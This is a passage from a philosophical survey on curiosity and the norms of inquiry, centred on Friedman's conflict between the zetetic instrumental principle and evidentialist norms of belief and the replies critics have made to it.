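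This suggests comparing curiosity with fear. Being afraid of a harmless spider is unpleasant, which gives a person some reason to leave the room, but the fear doesn't make the spider dangerous. Likewise, unsatisfied curiosity is a nuisance and satisfying it can be a pleasure, so being curious about the sand gives someone a reason to count it. This reason is usually weak, and it would disappear if a swim got rid of the curiosity. People have a different kind of reason to investigate how cells age, and they would still have it if everyone got bored. On this view, curiosity is misplaced when it is far stronger than the question deserves. A defender of Goldman could reply that the question about cells matters only because people have an interest in their health. That may be so, but an interest in health isn't curiosity.

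Curiosity about a trivial fact can also be part of a broader curiosity. In *Two Kinds of Curiosity*, Daniela Dover argues that philosophers and psychologists have concentrated on curiosity that aims to answer specific questions. She contrasts this with a more open-ended curiosity about a particular person or thing, which continues after a question is answered. Someone falling in love may want to know what the other person ate for breakfast as a child. They want this trivial fact as part of getting to know the other person, and learning it will probably make them more curious. Information-gap models don't describe this well, because there is no definite gap to close.

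Psychologists draw a distinction similar to Dover's, though not quite the same, since both of their kinds of curiosity can be about a single question. Jordan Litman separates curiosity as interest, which people enjoy, from curiosity as deprivation, which they want to end. Ten and colleagues report that people prone to interest curiosity were more curious about trivia questions they had no answer to, while people prone to deprivation curiosity were more curious about questions whose answers were on the tip of their tongue.

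### Inquisitiveness and the incurious person

If curiosity can be misplaced, it isn't always a virtue, but Lani Watson describes a trait that is, inquisitiveness. On Watson's account, inquisitive people are characteristically motivated to engage sincerely in good questioning. Sincere questioners ask because they want to improve their own epistemic position, which excludes a barrister who questions a witness only for the jury's benefit. Good questioning takes skill, because one has to ask a suitable person about something worthwhile at a suitable time. A child who asks "Why?" forty times in a row may be very curious without yet being inquisitive in this sense.

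A hypothetical archivist named Nora believes what her evidence supports, is confident to the right degree, and corrects her mistakes when someone points them out. But she never wonders about anything. When a box of unlabelled letters arrives, she records its size and puts it on a shelf.

Nora doesn't seem irrational in the way that someone with inconsistent beliefs is, because none of her attitudes clash. Whitcomb and Millson's requirements to wonder apply only to people who are already asking something. If she needs an answer, she can look for it without being curious, as Masny's weary detective does. She would be irrational if she wanted to identify the letters and took no steps to do so, but she doesn't want to. Flores and Woodard could say that she is violating a duty to gather evidence, but only if she has views on matters about which she has gathered too little.

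Nora does lack Watson's virtue, and this is a shortcoming regardless of the quality of her beliefs. Someone who inquires only when they already have a use for the answer will miss answers whose use nobody could foresee. The letters might be the only record of a lost village, but Nora would have to open them to find out. Experiments on learning progress support this, since people have to try an unfamiliar task before they can tell whether they will improve at it.

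How serious the shortcoming is depends on how many subjects it covers and what the person does with their life. A nurse who is incurious about history but always wants to know why a patient is getting worse is hardly at fault. More curiosity also may not mean more learning. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* reports on infants who could choose which objects to hear named. The researchers expected them to learn the names better than infants who had no choice, but found no evidence that they did.

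### Prying, gossip and morbid interest

Curiosity can also be morally misplaced. A guest who sees a friend's diary on a table has a strong moral reason not to read it, but it doesn't follow that they shouldn't be curious about what it says. On Haziza's account, curiosity is a desire that other desires can outweigh, so a guest who is very curious but leaves the diary closed has done nothing wrong. Liquin's results make it psychologically realistic to separate feeling from action in this way, since people took the effort into account when they chose what to do, even though it hardly affected how curious they felt.

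The same reasoning applies to most gossip. Spreading a rumour about a neighbour's divorce is wrong mainly because it harms the neighbour, and silently wondering about it causes no such harm. Still, curiosity affects what people notice and remember, so someone who dwells on the neighbour's marriage may find it harder not to pry. That is a reason to think about something else, but a prudential one, like a dieter's reason not to think about cake.

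Morbid interest is more difficult, because the attitude itself sometimes seems objectionable. Suppose two people want to know exactly how the victims of a train crash died. One is an engineer who wants to design safer carriages, and the other enjoys imagining the victims' pain. Even if neither ever asks, the second person's curiosity seems bad because it expresses cruelty. If curiosity is a desire, we should expect this, since we criticise people for cruel desires they never act on. But most people who slow down to look at an accident aren't enjoying anyone's suffering. They may be frightened, or trying to understand how something so terrible could happen, and the objection to their behaviour is that they are blocking the road and staring at people who would rather be left alone.

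## Whether norms of inquiry are epistemic, and how they conflict with norms of belief

People who have found a question worth answering still have to ignore a great deal to answer it. Friedman gives the example of someone in the window business who needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. The best way to find out is to stand outside Grand Central Station and count them, which takes an hour of concentration. During that hour she could learn many other things, either from her surroundings or by drawing new conclusions from what she already knows. She does hardly any of this, because it would make her lose count.

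That seems sensible, but Friedman argues that it brings two plausible norms into conflict:

- Zetetic instrumental principle (ZIP): if one wants to figure out a question, one ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out.
- Evidence norm: if one has excellent evidence for a proposition at a given time, one may form a belief in it at that time.

ZIP is the general idea that people should take the means to their ends, applied to inquiry. The evidence norm is a weak form of evidentialism, since it permits people to believe what their evidence supports but doesn't oblige them to. Friedman adds a similar norm for knowledge that permits people to come to know anything they are in a position to know. She knows of no epistemologist who explicitly denies either permission.

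### How the conflict arises

Suppose the window-counter needs the number by the end of the day and must start now to get it in time. She has jogged more than 10,000 miles in her life, and what she remembers about her running is enough to show it, but she has never worked this out.

1. She wants to figure out how many windows there are, and she can do so only if she counts without interruption from now on.
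2. By ZIP, she ought to count now.
3. She can't count reliably while working out how far she has jogged.
4. If someone ought to do one thing, they may not do another thing that is incompatible with it.
5. So she may not now form the belief that she has jogged more than 10,000 miles.
6. She has excellent evidence that she has. By the evidence norm, she may now form that belief.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other. The window-counter can still comply with both norms, because nobody has to use a permission, but one norm permits an act that the other forbids. This might not matter if the norms belonged to different systems, just as it doesn't matter that a club's rules allow something the law forbids. But Friedman thinks both would be epistemic norms. Epistemic norms would then contradict each other in almost every inquiry that takes concentration, including working out one's share of a restaurant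 bill.

The argument's assumptions are fairly modest. ZIP requires inquirers to take only the necessary means, not the best ones, and Friedman restricts her examples to urgent inquiries that people have good reason to pursue. The distracting belief needn't be about something trivial, since the window-counter may badly want to know how far she has jogged. Friedman's point therefore differs from the advice not to clutter one's mind. The conflict does depend on human limitations, because a creature that could count and do other calculations at the same time would not need to ignore anything.

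One might avoid the contradiction by giving ZIP wide scope. It would then forbid wanting to know the number while failing to count, and the window-counter could comply by giving up the question. Friedman replies that ZIP would still forbid wanting to know the number while forming the belief about jogging, a combination that looks fine as far as the evidence is concerned. And if the window-counter has excellent reason to find out the number, it seems she simply ought to count.

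Another option is that the evidence norm gives only a provisional permission, which ZIP can override. But then people would often not be epistemically permitted, in the end, to believe what their evidence supports. Friedman thinks this is not very different from rejecting the evidence norm.

### When the norms require belief, or concern having it

Many epistemologists accept stronger norms, on which people *ought* to believe what their evidence supports. Others state their norms in terms of *having* beliefs instead of forming them. Each version changes the conflict:

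| What the evidence norm says | What follows for the belief about jogging | How this fits with ZIP |
|---|---|---|
| One may form the belief | She may form it now | ZIP forbids the same act |
| One ought to form the belief | She ought to form it now | She can't comply with both norms, whatever she does |
| One may have the belief | She may have it now | There is no direct contradiction, but she may have a belief that she may not acquire |
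| One ought to have the belief | She ought to have it now | She ought to be in a state that she may not get into |

A duty to form beliefs makes the conflict worse than a permission would, because it leaves the window-counter no way to do everything she ought to do. Some philosophers would say that such duties only describe an ideal that nobody has to meet. But Friedman points out that this ideal is very different from the ideal of a good inquirer. Someone who spent the hour watching the street might learn far more than the window-counter, and so come closer to believing everything their evidence supports, while failing to answer the question they came to answer.

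Norms about having beliefs avoid the contradiction, because ZIP forbids the window-counter from spending time forming the belief but not from having it. Friedman doubts that this helps much. The best explanation of why someone ought to form a belief is usually that they ought to have it, so we should expect that where one requirement holds, the other does too. If so, the original conflict returns.

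### The case for a single set of norms

Friedman sees four ways to respond. We could accept that epistemology gives inconsistent advice, deny that ZIP is a genuine norm of inquiry, separate norms of inquiry from epistemic norms, or reject the evidence norm. She finds rejecting the evidence norm the least bad option. Separating the two kinds of norms is probably more tempting, but it conflicts with her unity thesis, the view that epistemic norms and norms of inquiry are the same norms.

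She argues that norms of inquiry are epistemic because people inquire to gain knowledge and understanding, and these norms govern how they should do it. It would be odd if epistemology covered how people should use information that happens to reach them, but not how they should get the information they need. Epistemologists already discuss epistemic norms for assertion and action, so they can't assume that such norms apply only to belief. ZIP can be epistemic even though it concerns means and ends. On one well-established view, people ought to follow their evidence because doing so is a means to knowledge or true belief, and those who hold this view still count norms about evidence as epistemic.

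Friedman's case that epistemic norms are norms of inquiry is more of a challenge than an argument. She asks what these norms are, and why anyone should conform to them, if they don't tell people how to find things out.

Giving up the evidence norm doesn't mean that people may never believe what their evidence supports. Friedman expects that they may when this serves their inquiries in the right way. But it does mean that someone can make an epistemic mistake by coming to know something. Suppose a diner who should be working out the bill eavesdrops instead, and learns that a person at the next table had 28 guests for Thanksgiving. The following claims can't all be true:

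- If someone knows something, their belief in it is justified.
- If a newly formed belief is justified, it was epistemically permissible to form it.
- The diner knows about the 28 guests, but it wasn't epistemically permissible to form that belief.

Friedman would keep the claim about the diner and give up one of the general principles. An evidentialist will find this hard to accept, because it means that even perfect evidence isn't enough to make forming a belief epistemically permissible.

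### Whether ZIP is only practical advice

Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that ZIP is a practical norm, so its conflict with the evidence norm is a familiar kind of conflict. In an example from Robert Nozick, a mother sees courtroom evidence that convinces everyone else that her son committed a serious crime. Her evidence supports believing that he is guilty, but the belief would make her miserable. Most philosophers would say that she has epistemic reason to believe it and practical reason not to, and few would conclude that epistemology is inconsistent.

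Falbo argues that ZIP is practical by comparing inquiry with shopping for a gourmet dinner. The shopper's goal is gastronomic, but we don't need special gastronomic norms to explain why they should go to the shop. Likewise, the window-counter's goal is epistemic, but it doesn't follow that the norms for pursuing it are epistemic too. Falbo also raises a problem from Sophie Horowitz. People inquire badly when they are hungry, so if whatever helps someone find an answer is epistemically required, hungry people will be epistemically required to eat sandwiches.

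Christoph Kelp, who thinks that inquiry constitutively aims at knowledge, could reply that people can go shopping without wanting a gourmet dinner, but they can't inquire without trying to find something out. Kelp thinks that an activity with a built-in aim has norms of its own. The rules of chess, for example, don't require hungry players to eat. Falbo objects that many activities have built-in aims, so baseball and Pokémon would each need a separate kind of normativity. Also, chess has fixed rules because people designed it that way, but nobody designed inquiry.

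The sandwich problem is serious for anyone who calls a norm epistemic just because following it promotes knowledge. It is less serious for someone who counts only norms about gathering and thinking through evidence as epistemic. McWilliams's distinction between being part of forming a well-founded belief and merely preparing for it might help. Counting windows is part of how the window-counter forms a well-founded belief about their number, while eating lunch is only preparation. Friedman doesn't draw this distinction, but it seems compatible with her main point that it is arbitrary to start epistemology at the moment of belief.

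Friedman notes that if ZIP is practical, practical norms will regularly forbid people to form beliefs that epistemic norms allow. Steglich-Petersen spells out a resulting worry, that it is unclear what force an epistemic permission has if it doesn't determine what people may believe all things considered. But permissions are often limited in this way. The rules of chess allow a player to take a queen that they have promised their child not to take, and this doesn't make the rules pointless. An epistemic permission may mean only that there is no epistemic objection to a belief.

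This still leaves Friedman's question of why anyone should conform to epistemic norms if not to advance their inquiries. Falbo suggests that epistemologists may not have to answer it. Moral norms apply even when they conflict with a person's interests and goals, and the same could be true of epistemic norms.

### Judging the inquiry and judging the belief

Even if some norms of inquiry are epistemic, they may not contradict norms of belief. Thorstad argues in *Inquiry and the epistemic* that norms of inquiry evaluate a process and norms of belief evaluate its result, and that a process and its result often deserve different verdicts. Suppose Mudge sees a child drowning in a lake and flips a coin to decide whether to help. It lands heads, so she intends to save the child. She ought to have that intention, but she ought not to have reached it by flipping a coin.

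Suppose Holmes is interviewing a witness about a murder and notices a bird flying strangely outside the window. If he watches the bird instead of listening, he inquires irrationally, but he may form perfectly rational beliefs about the bird. These judgments are consistent because they apply to different things, his conduct of the inquiry and his beliefs.

Thorstad thinks this is also fairer to evidentialists. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman originally defined evidentialism as the view that an attitude is justified if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. Feldman later described it as "a theory about synchronic rationality", meaning rationality at a single moment, and denied that it addresses how to inquire over time. So evidentialists needn't have meant that someone counting windows may stop and think about jogging.

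Thorstad agrees with Friedman that such a permission would be false when it conflicts with ZIP, but they disagree about whether traditional epistemology is committed to it. Thorstad is right about Conee and Feldman's statement, but his point doesn't cover everyone who says that people may form beliefs on good evidence. An account of belief that never applied to forming beliefs would also be less useful than many epistemologists hoped.

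Falbo objects that norms of inquiry can apply to beliefs themselves. In one example, Enzo is a rude and inconsiderate scientist whose colleagues dislike him, and he has overwhelming evidence of this. But he can't do his research if he thinks people dislike him. Through wishful thinking, he comes to believe he is the friendliest person in the lab, and his work goes well. If he needs this belief to answer his questions, a norm like ZIP seems to favour it, whereas a norm about evidence forbids it. The two norms would then apply to the same belief.

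Thorstad discusses a similar case, in which a laboratory head ignores evidence that her employees don't love her. His treatment of it suggests replying that it may be rational for Enzo to get himself into this state of mind even though the resulting belief is irrational. That reply is plausible as long as ZIP concerns only what people do. But someone who accepts Friedman's unity thesis can't easily make it, because it relies on a standard for beliefs that doesn't come from inquiry. Enzo's case is therefore a bigger problem for the unity thesis than for Thorstad.

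### Norms for people who take a stand

Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, accepts that ZIP is epistemic but thinks that the evidence norm has the wrong form. The question of what to believe about a proposition is different from the question of whether to take any attitude to it at all. Evidence bears on the first, so the norm should be conditional:

- If one has excellent evidence for a proposition, then one ought to believe it if one takes an attitude to it.

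"Taking an attitude" means starting to believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment. The window-counter can comply with this norm by taking no attitude toward how far she has jogged, so it doesn't conflict with ZIP. The norm has wide scope, so if she has started to think about her jogging and can still stop, she can comply by stopping. If she can't stop, ZIP doesn't require her to, because Friedman assumes that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

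Evidentialists already had reason to limit any duty to believe because of Nelson's and Harman's worries about endless and trivial beliefs, so the change isn't just a way to avoid Friedman's conclusion. Haziza points out that Feldman proposed a similar conditional norm in 2000.

Haziza also offers a permissive version, on which one *may* believe what one has excellent evidence for if one takes an attitude to it. Suppose the window-counter has started to form an opinion about her jogging but could still stop. If the norm permits her to form the belief at that point, it permits what ZIP forbids, and the contradiction returns. To avoid this, the norm must mean only that belief would be an acceptable attitude for her to settle on, which leaves open whether she may settle on one now.

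The most pressing objection is that if the diner already believes something against her evidence, it seems she ought to revise it, even though she has a bill to work out. Haziza replies that she ought to revise it only if she reconsiders the matter. We need this condition anyway, because someone with two unsupported beliefs can't revise both at once. The reply is consistent, but it means that people can avoid the duty by never thinking about their beliefs again. Any fault in doing that would lie in how they inquire.

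Haziza also denies that a belief is impermissible just because someone formed it at the wrong time. A student who photographs himself in an exam where phones are banned breaks a rule by taking the photograph, but not by having it afterwards. When the diner has paid the bill and thinks about the 28 guests again, it would be absurd for her to stop believing that there are 28. Her evidence still supports the belief, and there is no longer anything else she should be doing.

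How someone forms a belief often affects whether it is justified. Beliefs that come from wishful thinking, for example, are unjustified because wishful thinking is a bad way to respond to evidence. The diner, however, only got the timing wrong. This is a good reason to reject the principle that a newly formed belief is justified only if it was permissible to form it, at least if "permissible" takes into account everything else the person should have been finding out. Friedman could accept this, since she already has to give up either that principle or the one linking knowledge to justification. But it makes her conclusion less dramatic, because the diner's belief can be justified knowledge even if the diner was wrong to acquire it at that time.

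### Deriving reasons for belief from reasons to inquire

Steglich-Petersen agrees with Friedman that norms of belief should give way, and tries to say what should replace them. He opposes Thomas Kelly's view that reasons to investigate depend on a person's goals while reasons to believe don't. In Kelly's example, someone who hears a noise has an instrumental reason to turn round and look. But once they see a cat, their reason to believe that it made the noise is their evidence.

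Steglich-Petersen argues that both kinds of reason come from his principle about taking the means to what one has reason to achieve. Figuring out what made the noise involves at least coming to believe the true answer, so the principle can give someone a reason for belief as well as a reason to turn round. The principle appeals to what people have reason to achieve rather than, as ZIP does, to what they want to figure out. Someone who wants to count the blades of grass on their lawn, for no good reason, may have no reason to do so.

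One advantage of an account based on reasons, independent of the rest of the theory, is that reasons for and against the same act don't contradict each other, as a permission and a prohibition would. The window-counter can have some reason to find out how far she has jogged and a stronger reason to keep counting.

Beliefs that don't result from inquiry are harder to explain. In an example from Falbo, Giada is reading under a tree when she looks up and comes to believe that a bird has just flown past. She wasn't trying to find anything out, and she may never have any use for the information, but her belief is plainly rational. If reasons for belief come from reasons to inquire, it is unclear what reason she has. A defender of that view could say that everyone always has some reason to want true beliefs. Falbo thinks the simpler explanation is that Giada's belief fits her evidence.

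Falbo also doubts that people have epistemic reason to investigate questions they don't care about. Someone who hates going to the dentist may have reason to find out whether their gums are healthy, but that reason seems to be practical. Steglich-Petersen can answer that his principle only passes on reasons people already have and isn't meant to create new demands of this kind. But then it is less clear why the reasons it passes on should count as epistemic.

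### The same evidence and a different verdict

In *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, Domínguez presents Friedman's proposal as a dilemma in which we must either revise the norms of belief or show what is wrong with the case for unity. Domínguez takes the second option, partly because the revision goes further than Friedman suggests.

Erika is out for a walk with nothing to do. She looks up whether the local cinema is showing her favourite film, and learns from a reliable website that it starts at eight. Eric, an estate agent, is supposed to be checking a property for problems before his clients arrive in five minutes. He looks up the same film on the same website and forms the same belief, which leaves him no time to check the bathroom. If ZIP is an epistemic norm, Erika was epistemically permitted to form her belief but Eric was not, even though they had the same evidence and responded to it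 in the same way.

Domínguez thinks the only difference between them is practical. Some philosophers already allow practical matters to affect knowledge, but usually because acting on a false belief could have bad consequences. For example, LeBron might board the wrong train. Eric's case is stranger because the practical matters that count against his belief about the film have nothing to do with the film.

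Friedman could insist that a person's research agenda is an epistemic matter, so Eric and Erika do differ epistemically. But this wouldn't explain what is good about Eric's belief. He looked at a reliable website instead of guessing, and only a norm about evidence accounts for that difference. As Domínguez says, that norm seems to have an independent role.

One might also defend Eric by saying that he can't really have wanted to inspect the property if he took out his phone. Domínguez replies that nobody would then ever count as distracted. The window-counter could lose count while watching a passer-by and claim that her priorities had changed, so Friedman's original conflict would disappear.

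In another of Domínguez's cases, Marcus is sitting in the street when he should be at home doing a school assignment. He sees a man run into number 12, and the police arrive and ask where the man went. If Marcus wasn't epistemically permitted to form his belief, it seems puzzling that he may pass it on and that the police may rely on it. This may be less puzzling than Domínguez suggests, since someone who reads a novel when they should be working can still tell a friend how it ends. But the case does show that when we decide whether to rely on what someone tells us, we want to know what evidence they have, not what else they should have been doing.

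This contrast is central to Cao's talk *Evaluative Epistemic Norms*, which distinguishes two sets of norms for belief. One set guides people in generating knowledge, and Friedman is right that these norms need significant revision. The other provides standards for assessing beliefs when people pass on knowledge and hold each other to account, and these standards apply to everyone, whatever they are inquiring into. On this view, the conflict arises only when we mistake standards of assessment for guidance. Under the guiding norms, the window-counter should go on counting, but if she formed the belief about jogging, others could still assess it as well supported.

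This handles Marcus and Eric very well. But it may separate guidance from assessment too sharply, because people also use evidence to guide themselves. When the window-counter has finished and asks herself how far she has jogged, "believe what the evidence supports" is the advice she needs, even if she will never tell anyone the answer. Cao could include this advice among the revised norms that guide inquiry, but then the two sets of norms would overlap a good deal.

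Fleisher's *Epistemic Practices* also gives social practices a central role, but uses them to support a unified theory of belief and inquiry. On this theory, epistemic norms are the internal rules of epistemic social practices. This resembles Kelp's comparison with chess, except that the rules belong to practices instead of coming directly from inquiry's aim. The theory therefore doesn't require that somebody designed inquiry, though it does need to explain which practices count as epistemic.

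### Whether inquiry has any epistemic norms

Feldman left the choice of what to investigate to morality and prudence, so he probably wouldn't have seen the window-counter as a problem. He could agree that she ought to finish counting but deny that this "ought" is epistemic. Kelly's position is similar, except that he counts inquiring well as part of what he calls theoretical rationality. Steglich-Petersen reports that Kelly supports the division between inquiring well and responding well to evidence by imagining two people. One believes exactly what their evidence supports but is hopeless at finding out what they need to know, and the other is excellent at getting evidence but draws the wrong conclusions from it.

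In 2022 Thorstad went further than in his earlier paper and argued that there are no epistemic norms of inquiry. He claims that the reasons philosophers had for thinking that belief has special epistemic norms don't apply to inquiry, and his argument doesn't rely on a definition of "epistemic".

People seem unable to believe things for practical reasons. An offer of money can't by itself make someone believe that it is raining, but it can easily make them look out of the window. Thorstad notes that people inquire to satisfy their curiosity, plan for retirement or settle a bet. He also notes that philosophers who deny that there are practical reasons for belief often describe supposed examples as reasons to *get oneself* to believe something. The usual way to do that is to inquire, so the argument that only evidence can be a reason for belief supports the view that there are practical reasons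 for inquiry.

Another reason comes from ordinary language. We can call the mother in Nozick's example justified in believing that her son is guilty, even though the belief makes her miserable. This suggests that we have a notion of justification that ignores practical consequences. By contrast, if someone reading philosophy sees smoke outside, we say they should go and find out what is burning, without first asking whether they would learn more from the book.

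The remaining reason is that epistemic justification helps explain other things, such as what knowledge is and what settles whether to believe something. But knowledge is a status of beliefs, not of inquiries, and whether to inquire depends instead on how much the answer matters, how hard it would be to get and what else the person could be doing.

Thorstad grants that the prospect of knowledge can be a reason to inquire, and even an epistemic reason, but he denies that such reasons add up to a separate, epistemic "ought". His argument shifts the burden of proof to defenders of epistemic norms of inquiry rather than ruling those norms out, since inquiry could have them for reasons that don't apply to belief. Flores and Woodard offer one such reason when they claim that people lose epistemic trust in careless evidence-gatherers. The smoke example also leaves room for a narrower type of assessment.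 We can say that a detective was right to go home to her family and also that her day's work was incomplete as an investigation. But Thorstad could reply that this assessment doesn't imply that she ought, in any sense, to have stayed.

### What depends on the word "epistemic"

Much of this dispute doesn't affect practice. Friedman, Falbo and Thorstad can all agree that the window-counter should keep counting, and that if she stopped to think about her jogging she might come to know how far she had run. Falbo and Thorstad also both think that epistemologists should study inquiry, whether or not its norms are epistemic.

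Whether ZIP is epistemic or practical matters to evidentialism, because if ZIP is epistemic and applies to the same acts as the evidence norm, one of them has to change, whereas the evidence norm can stay as it is if ZIP is practical. Haziza's conditional version requires many philosophers to restate their norms, but evidentialists already had reason to make that change.

It also affects how we criticise people. If we look for a loss of trust, as Flores and Woodard do, Eric's belief about the film is faultless, because learning that he should have been working gives us no reason to doubt that the film starts at eight. But we might well be less willing to rely on him to find out whether a property has problems. If that counts as a loss of epistemic trust, his fault is epistemic but lies in how he inquires, not in what he believes. This supports treating at least some norms of inquiry as epistemic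 without making every norm of belief depend on them.

Norms of inquiry may also be too varied for a single answer. Falbo's comparison with shopping and Thorstad's contrast between beliefs and actions both concern inquiry as an *activity*. The ignorance norm, read as a ban on wondering about what one knows, concerns a combination of attitudes, so neither argument counts against its being epistemic. If the window-counter gets distracted and loses count, her mistake is much like missing a train, but if she knows the number and still wonders what it is, her mistake, if it is one, is more like having contradictory beliefs.
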